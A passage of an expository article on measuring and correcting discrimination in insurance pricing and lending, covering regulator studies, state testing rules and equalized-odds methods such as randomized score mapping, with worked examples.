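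Systematic errors have no such limit. Claims payments depend on how much cover people buy, and ProPublica could adjust for this only in California. If drivers in minority areas of Illinois tend to buy less cover, the state's figures understate the cost of insuring the teacher there, since she buys the same cover everywhere. An understatement of $20 per car would add about $45 to the false gap. The figures for minority areas would have to be about $70 too low to produce the largest gap, $158, in this way. Timing could also matter, because Huang and Hooker compare 2017 premiums with losses from 2012 to 2014. Errors that overstate risk in minority areas would hide part of a real gap.

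ProPublica found that average loss explained little of the variation in premiums. This could mean that premiums have little to do with risk, as ProPublica inferred, or that average loss is a poor measure of risk. Later journalism also lacked a good measure of risk. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) studied the state's seven largest insurers but could not compare their prices with their past losses.

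### Evidence from insurers' own risk estimates

A regulator can demand data that journalists cannot get. In the United Kingdom, Citizens Advice's *Discriminatory pricing* estimated that people of colour might be paying £250 a year more for car insurance than White people. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British insurers, then collected records from firms with 57% of the market. In *Motor Insurance Pricing and Local Area Ethnicity in England and Wales*, Barakov, Barrett and colleagues report the regulator's staff analysis of 6.1 million policies.

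For each policy they had the insurer's *expected claims cost*, its own forecast of what the customer's claims would cost. This is much closer than an average over all drivers in an area to the z the industry had asked for. They had no record of customers' ethnicity, so they used the minority share of each customer's local area, which typically had 1,000 to 3,000 residents. Their regression also controlled for age group, the type of policy, whether the area was urban or rural and how long the customer had been with the firm.

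The table gives some of their results. The last column is the part of the average premium that remains unexplained when they compare each place with an imaginary all-White area.

| Place | Minority share | Average premium | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipswich | 6% | £356 | £4 |
| Bradford | 21% | £543 | £13 |
| Brixton | 35% | £635 | £22 |
| West London | 38% | £767 | £24 |
| Luton | 43% | £627 | £28 |

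Without the controls, the difference for Luton was almost £300. The remaining £28 is a little under 5% of the premium. Barakov and colleagues suggest it may reflect overheads, risks the forecasts miss, or an extra charge where an insurer has too few customers to be sure of its forecast. They could not check because they did not have the insurers' full formulas.

The controls had much less effect in Illinois. The raw difference between minority and other areas was $126, and the average of the 34 adjusted gaps was still about $84. British insurers may price closer to risk, or the forecasts may capture risk that an area-wide average misses. The two studies are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

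If an insurer's model overstates the cost of customers in minority areas, their premiums will be too high, but controlling for the forecast will hide the overcharge. This is included-variable bias, as with the diploma in *Griggs*. Barakov and colleagues therefore compared forecasts with the claims insurers paid. Forecasts exceeded payments by a roughly constant amount in most areas, and by somewhat more in the tenth of areas with the largest minority shares. As a percentage of the forecast, however, the excess fell as the minority share rose.

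This gives some support to the forecasts, but the payment data were poor. In 53% of cases the payment was missing or zero, and the researchers often could not tell whether a zero meant there had been no claim. When they left out the zeros, the pattern reversed, and payments rose faster than forecasts as the minority share increased. Areas with large minority shares were also underrepresented in the data.

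Many insurers base prices partly on scores calculated from customers' credit histories. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission concluded that this probably makes Black and Hispanic drivers pay relatively more, as The Markup's *Why Stopping Algorithmic Inequality Requires Taking Race Into Account* (2024) recounts. ProPublica's design excludes this effect because its teacher has excellent credit wherever she lives. Credit scores therefore cannot have caused the gaps in Illinois, and any disparity from them would add to those gaps. Whether that disparity counts as discrimination depends on whether credit history belongs in z.

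### What state rules tell insurers to test

The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) summarises a 2021 state act that prohibits insurers from discriminating unfairly by race, sex, religion, disability and several other attributes, including through algorithms and outside data sources. Two years later, the Colorado Division of Insurance drafted a rule, *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, that set out a statistical test. The draft covered only life insurance, but it is unusually specific about every part of the comparison.

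| Part of the test | Colorado's 2023 draft for life insurers |
|---|---|
| Outcome, x | Approval of an application; premium per $1,000 of cover |
| Protected attribute, a | Estimated race or ethnicity: Hispanic, Black or Asian Pacific Islander, each compared with White |
| Discriminatory attributes, z | Policy type, amount of cover, age, gender and tobacco use, all optional |
| Tolerance | 5 percentage points for approvals; 5% of the average premium |

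Insurers would estimate race from each person's first name, surname and address. The permitted z leaves out medical history, even though the draft elsewhere accepts medical history as a traditional basis for pricing life insurance. If one group had worse health on average, the resulting difference in premiums would count against the insurer at this stage. The draft also allows gender in z, even though the act protects it, because the test concerns only race.

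An insurer would have to investigate further only if a difference was both statistically significant and reached the tolerance. A small insurer with a large gap could therefore avoid investigation because it had too few customers for a significant result. An equivalence test would prevent this. The next stage is much stricter, because the insurer would refit its model with and without race, and any outside data source whose coefficient changed at all would count as unfairly discriminatory. Coefficients almost always change slightly when a new variable enters a regression, so nearly every source would fail if the rule were read literally. Huang and Hooker's 10% threshold is one way to avoid this. They also attribute their ratio of 0.80 to Colorado, but the draft contains only the 5% tolerances.

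Colorado had not adopted a testing rule for life, car or health insurers when it reissued its bulletin on the subject on June 10, 2026. Until it adopts one, insurers do not have to describe such tests in their annual reports, according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*. In October 2025, the state extended a separate rule on governance and risk management to car insurers, with full compliance due by July 2026. That rule explicitly covers data from devices that record how people drive, according to The Actuarial Review.

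New York's guidance is broader. In July 2024, its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter covering all insurers authorised in the state that use AI or outside consumer data for underwriting or pricing (Katten, *NYDFS Releases Circular Letter on the Use of AI and Data*). Insurers must carry out and document a three-step assessment, according to Alston & Bird (2024).

Here x is the underwriting or pricing outcome and a is membership of any protected class, but z is unspecified. Huang and Hooker examined the January 2024 proposal, which the final letter closely follows. The proposal suggests several measures, such as the ratio between two groups' approval rates and the standardised difference between their averages. An insurer can calculate each measure from the raw outcomes, which tests demographic parity, or after controlling for legitimate factors, which tests conditional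 parity. The proposal does not say which to use, and Huang and Hooker's account of it mentions no numerical tolerance. Two New York insurers with identical prices could therefore report different results if one compares all customers and the other compares only those at equal risk.

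## How can a system be made to satisfy conditional parity?

A firm that knows z when it decides can correct its decisions one stratum at a time. If it scores senior staff for bonuses and the men score higher, it can rank senior men and senior women separately and reward the same share of each. Equalized odds is harder to satisfy because z is the true outcome. A lender learns who repays only after it decides, so it can't apply one rule to future repayers and another to future defaulters, but it still has to approve men and women at the same rate within each of those strata.

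### Passing scores through a random mapping

Ritov and colleagues solve this by changing the scores at random, with different probabilities for each group. Let f(i | a, y) be the share of people with score i among those in group a with true result y, which the lender can estimate from past records. Let K_men(i, j) be the probability that a man with score i receives the output j, and define K_women(i, j) in the same way. The requirement is

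Σᵢ f(i | men, y) × K_men(i, j) = Σᵢ f(i | women, y) × K_women(i, j)

for every output j and both values of y. Each side is the share of a group that ends up with output j. The probabilities K can't be negative, and for each score they must add up to 1. They do not depend on y, so the lender can apply them without knowing who will repay.

A solution always exists. If K sends every score to the same output, both sides are 1 for that output and 0 for all others. But a lender that gives everyone the same answer might as well not have scores, so Ritov and colleagues look for the solution that distorts the scores least. They minimise

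Σ cᵢ × |j − j(i)|^α × K(i, j),

where the sum runs over both groups, all scores and all outputs. Here j(i) is the output that corresponds naturally to score i, cᵢ is the importance of leaving that score alone, and α sets how steeply the penalty grows with the size of the change. The only unknowns are the probabilities K, and they enter both the penalty and the constraints linearly. This makes the problem a *linear program*, which standard software can solve. Ritov and colleagues add the condition that a higher score never leads to a lower output on average.

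The idea goes back to Hardt, Price and Srebro's *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), where they minimise the loss from wrong decisions instead of the distortion. For two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, their linear program has four unknowns, one for each combination of group and original prediction.

### An example with three score levels

Suppose a lender gives applicants a low, medium or high score. Among the men, 100 will repay and 100 will default, and the same is true of the women.

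| True result | Sex | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repay | Men | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Repay | Women | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Default | Men | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Default | Women | 70 | 20 | 10 |

Rejecting an applicant who would repay costs the lender 1 unit, and approving one who would default costs 1.5. With no constraint, the lender would approve men with high scores and women with medium or high scores, at a total cost of 130. It would then approve 50% of the men who would repay and 80% of the women who would repay.

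No fixed rule satisfies equalized odds here, except approving everyone or no one. So let the lender approve all high scores, reject all low ones, and approve medium scores with probability m for men and w for women. Matching the repayers and the defaulters gives two equations:

50 + 40m = 40 + 40w and 10 + 40m = 10 + 20w.

The solution is m = 1/4 and w = 1/2. The lender now approves 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. The cost rises to 140, which is the lowest possible for a mapping that satisfies equalized odds.

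Ritov and colleagues prove that both groups' scores generally need randomizing, and the table shows why. Randomizing scores can't make repayers and defaulters easier to tell apart. A high score is five times as common among men who repay as among men who default, while no score is more than four times as common among women who repay as among women who default. Randomizing can't raise the highest ratio, so randomizing only the women's scores can't make them match the men's. Randomizing only the men's scores can't produce a match either. The share of women with at least a medium score is 50 percentage points higher among repayers than among defaulters, and no way of splitting the men's scores into two groups gives a difference of more than 40 points.

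With a yes-or-no output, the lender could randomize only the men's scores, but this would raise the cost to 150. It would approve only the women with high scores, and match them by approving 75% of the men with high scores and about 6% of those with medium scores.

The solution with the lowest loss can be useless. If approving a defaulter cost 4.5 units, approving men with high scores would still be profitable, but under equalized odds the lender's best option would be to reject everyone. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) also allows for the possibility that the best corrected classifier gives everyone the same answer.

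Equal opportunity, which compares only the people who repay, is easier to satisfy. Hardt and his co-authors show that if the score is continuous, one fixed threshold for each group is enough.

### What randomizing costs

Ritov and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy in a simulation. One group has more ability on average, and the test also inflates that group's scores. They chose the inflation so that a given score yields the same best estimate of ability for both groups. Using the score the same way for everyone is therefore optimal and may look fair, even though, of two people with equal ability, the one from the stronger group gets the higher score on average.

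They report the *Brier score*, which is the mean squared error of a probability forecast. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% for everybody scores 0.25.

| Decision | Weaker group | Stronger group |
|---|---|---|
| Best decision | 0.1898 | 0.1820 |
| Best decision with two categories | 0.2064 | 0.1990 |
| After imposing equalized odds | 0.2092 | 0.2001 |

Compared with the best two-category decision, the constraint raised the error by 1.4% for the weaker group and 0.6% for the stronger one. Reducing the score to two categories raised the error far more. Ritov and colleagues call the constraint's impact minimal, which is true of this simulation, but the impact depends on how differently the score works in the two groups. It was about 8% in the lending example.

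When scores follow a bell curve, a simple correction shifts and rescales one group's scores so that both groups have the same average at each true result. It then adds noise to the group whose scores vary less. If the standard deviations after rescaling are 3 and 4, the first group needs noise with a variance of 16 − 9 = 7. When each person has several scores, each group may vary less than the other in some direction, and then both need noise.

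Ritov and colleagues applied this idea to the property damage premiums of Garrison Property and Casualty. After allowing for the risk of each zip code, they found that White customers paid on average $1.54 less than predicted (standard deviation $25.70) and minority customers $1.65 more (standard deviation $29.20). Insurers don't record race, so the researchers used each zip code's racial mix and assumed that every zip code has the same number of Garrison customers, which they admit is unrealistic.

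The correction moves each premium according to how far the White share of its zip code is from the average, and adds random variation in proportion to that share. Afterwards, both groups had an average gap of zero and a standard deviation of $29.80. For White customers, the increase in spread is equivalent to adding independent noise of about $15, nearly five times the original $3.19 difference between the groups' averages. Removing that difference alone would not have required any noise, which only makes the spreads equal. Matching averages and spreads also does not guarantee parity at each level of risk.

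An insurer is unlikely to use a random draw to set a premium, so Ritov and colleagues suggest letting "hardly relevant information" about the driver or the area shift the price a little instead. That would be difficult to explain to a regulator, and the information would have to be unrelated to both race and risk, or it could become a new proxy.

### Deciding by chance

In the lending example, two men with medium scores and identical records can get different answers. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) acknowledges that people may see this as unfair, but notes that a reasonably accurate classifier generally needs randomization to achieve exact parity.

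An applicant's odds of getting a loan can also look arbitrary. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) applied Hardt and colleagues' method to American credit scores. White applicants with a score of 24.5 had no chance of a loan, while those with 25 had a 50% chance, although the two groups were almost equally likely to default. White applicants with 49.5 also had a 50% chance, despite being far less likely to default than those with 25. Some Black applicants had a 97.2% chance, a probability the method gave no White applicant.

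Small and his co-authors replace these steps with curves along which the chance of approval rises gradually with the score. The curves keep the groups' error rates equal, and people with similar scores in the same group get similar odds of approval. This answers the complaint about thresholds, but individual decisions still depend on chance. The method also needs a finely graded score, because a lender that knows only "low", "medium" and "high" cannot rank the people rated "medium".

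Another objection is that randomizing may help nobody. *Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018) considers a classifier that makes more errors for group A than for group B, and a "fair" version that randomizes some of group B's decisions until the error rates match. This makes group B worse off without helping group A. The correction in the lending example does help one group, because it raises the approval rate of men who repay from 50% to 60%, although it lowers the women's rate from 80% to 60%. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) proves a broader result, that for almost every distribution, a policy that satisfies equalized odds is strongly Pareto dominated. This means there is another policy that decision makers with a wide range of priorities would all prefer.

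Hardt and his co-authors see the loss as an incentive. Under equalized odds, a lender's decisions can be no more accurate for any group than for the group its score predicts worst. The lender can recover the lost profit by collecting better information about that group. Without the constraint, it could leave those applicants to bear the errors. Whether lenders would respond this way is an empirical question.

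### Using the protected attribute to decide

The mapping requires the lender to know each applicant's sex. In the example, a woman with a medium score has a 50% chance of approval, while a man with the same score has a 25% chance. If an employer hired this way, a rejected man could argue that being a woman would have doubled his chance. His argument would be close to the but-for test in *Bostock*. The employer could not easily reply that the rule equalizes the groups' error rates, because the Court held that Title VII protects individuals. A correction meant to remove one kind of discrimination could therefore lead to a claim of disparate treatment.

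One common approach is to use the protected attribute in training but not when making decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, argue that this often achieves the same thing as using the attribute directly, but less well. If the other inputs reveal the attribute completely, a flexible model can reproduce any rule that uses it directly. If they reveal it only in part, the model has to rely on that partial information.

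They show this with invented hiring data in which men have more work experience and women tend to have longer hair. A model that selects on experience is 96% accurate, but hires women at 26% of the rate for men. Training it to equalise the rates without giving it anyone's sex brings the ratio to 105% and lowers accuracy to 74%, because the model now scores long hair favourably. Some short-haired women lose jobs they would have got before, and some long-haired men gain jobs.

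Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group is the most accurate way to bring selection rates closer together. The strongest candidates within each group are then always selected first, and the employer can also ensure that no one in the disadvantaged group loses a place. The proof does not settle whether such thresholds are legal. Lipton and colleagues point out that formally treating groups differently is not the same as disparate treatment in law, and that its legal status is debated.

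### Building the constraint into training

A correction after training can use only the information in the model's output. Hardt and his co-authors prove that this information is enough if the output is the best possible estimate of the probability of the true result. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2017) shows that the correction can fail badly when the output falls short of that.

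Suppose half of all applicants repay. Group membership predicts repayment correctly 91% of the time and payment history 90% of the time, and the two are independent among people with the same true outcome. A model trained only to minimize errors will use group membership alone, because it is slightly more reliable whenever the two disagree. The correction then has only one decision per group to work with. To satisfy equalized odds, it must give every applicant the same chance of approval, so it is right only half the time, even though payment history alone would have satisfied equalized odds with 90% accuracy. The same failure can occur when the model outputs a score but is limited to a few inputs.

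Woodworth and colleagues therefore impose the constraint twice. They first choose the rule with the fewest errors among those that nearly satisfy equalized odds on one half of the data. They then use the other half to correct that rule by randomly changing some of its predictions. The second step matters because some rules in a large collection will look fair on the training data by chance. The correction has only four probabilities to set, so it is much less likely to look fair by chance.

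This procedure makes nearly the best possible use of the data, but it may be impractical. Woodworth and colleagues prove that finding a good and nearly non-discriminatory rule takes exponential time in the worst case, even for rules that add up weighted inputs and check the sign of the total. The proof assumes that a certain problem about random logical formulas is computationally hard.

They propose a weaker condition, *equalized correlations*, that a computer can handle:

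cov(ŷ, a) = cov(ŷ, y) × cov(y, a) / var(y).

This constraint allows the prediction to vary with the protected attribute only as much as their separate relationships with the true result imply. It is the single-number version of the kernel test's formula, with the remainder set to zero. When the prediction is a weighted sum of inputs, the constraint is one linear equation, and the best solution can be calculated from the best unconstrained weighted sum. If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the constraint is equivalent to equalized odds. Otherwise, it can miss differences in spread or shape.

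Later methods enforce the full condition more closely. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) writes equalized odds for multi-class predictions as a set of linear constraints, which comes to 400 inequalities for two groups and ten classes. Xu instead adds a penalty to the training objective, the *conditional mutual information* between the prediction and the protected attribute given the true result. This quantity is zero exactly when equalized odds holds, and one can estimate it from counts when the variables are categorical. Training-time methods can need randomization too. Xu proves that the best trade-off between accuracy and equalized odds generally requires it, though choosing at random between two fixed predictors is enough to get arbitrarily close to that trade-off.

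### When z is continuous

Counting doesn't work when the true result is a continuous quantity, such as a grade or a crime rate. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) uses a training penalty that works with a continuous protected attribute, such as age, but only if the true result falls into a limited number of classes.

Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, allow both to be continuous. They give each training example the weight

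P(a) × P(y) / P(a, y),

and estimate the three densities from nearby examples. Suppose 20% of students are Black and 30% of all students get low grades. If race and grades were unrelated, 6% of students would be Black with low grades. If the real share is 10%, these students each get a weight of 0.6. In the weighted data, race no longer predicts grades.

One test used records of 1,994 American communities to predict crime rates. The method reduced a measure of how much the predictions depended on racial mix, given the true crime rate, from 0.205 to 0.011, while the mean squared error rose from 0.020 to 0.024. The measure relies on linear regressions, so it could miss more complicated dependence. None of the other methods in the comparison aimed at this form of parity.

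The theoretical guarantee for reweighting covers only the training data, and it assumes that the other inputs are independent of the protected attribute given the true result. Under that assumption, any model that left out the protected attribute would also satisfy the condition, so the case for reweighting rests on the experiments.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, prove more for a z that is available at decision time. Their z is a student's underlying ability, which is unrelated to group membership and which they assume can be worked out from the student's record and group. Under their causal model, counterfactual fairness is the same as conditional parity given ability.

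Their method divides ability into intervals. Within each interval, it finds a student's rank in her own group and replaces her predicted grade with the average, across groups, of the predicted grades at that rank. For example, if the predicted grade at the 80th percentile in an interval is 3.1 for women and 3.5 for men, and the groups are equally large, a woman at that percentile gets 3.3. The method involves no randomness, because predictions on a continuous scale can be matched across groups without breaking ties. It doesn't require true results, but it does require each student's group.

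Choosing the interval width involves the same trade-off as choosing an auditor's bins. With the best width, the remaining unfairness shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of students, so halving it takes about eight times as much data. Generali Lince and colleagues measure unfairness by a squared distance, so halving the distance itself takes about 64 times as much data. They also prove that no method can approach the best fair prediction at a faster rate in the worst case.

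The method was tested on the first-year grades of Black and White students at American law schools, with ability estimated in two ways. In the table, the uncorrected model scores 1 on every measure.

| Method | Error (causal model) | Unfairness (causal model) | Error (neural network) | Unfairness (neural network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict from ability alone | 1.086 | 0.002 | 1.003 | 0.4 |
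| Impose demographic parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 1.024 | 16.6 |
| Match ranks within ability intervals | 1.054 | 0.009 | 1.002 | 0.2 |

With ability estimated from a causal model, matching ranks removed 99% of the unfairness and raised the error by 5%. With the neural network's estimate, matching ranks removed 80% of the unfairness and barely raised the error. Imposing demographic parity made the unfairness conditional on the neural network's estimate more than 16 times worse.

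An organisation can also remove only part of the unfairness. The best prediction that keeps a quarter of the original unfairness is the midpoint between the original prediction and the fair one, and in theory it loses only a quarter as much accuracy as the fair one does. All these figures take the estimate of ability as given. If that estimate still partly reflects race, students whom the method treats as equally able may not be, and matching their grades will leave some of the bias.
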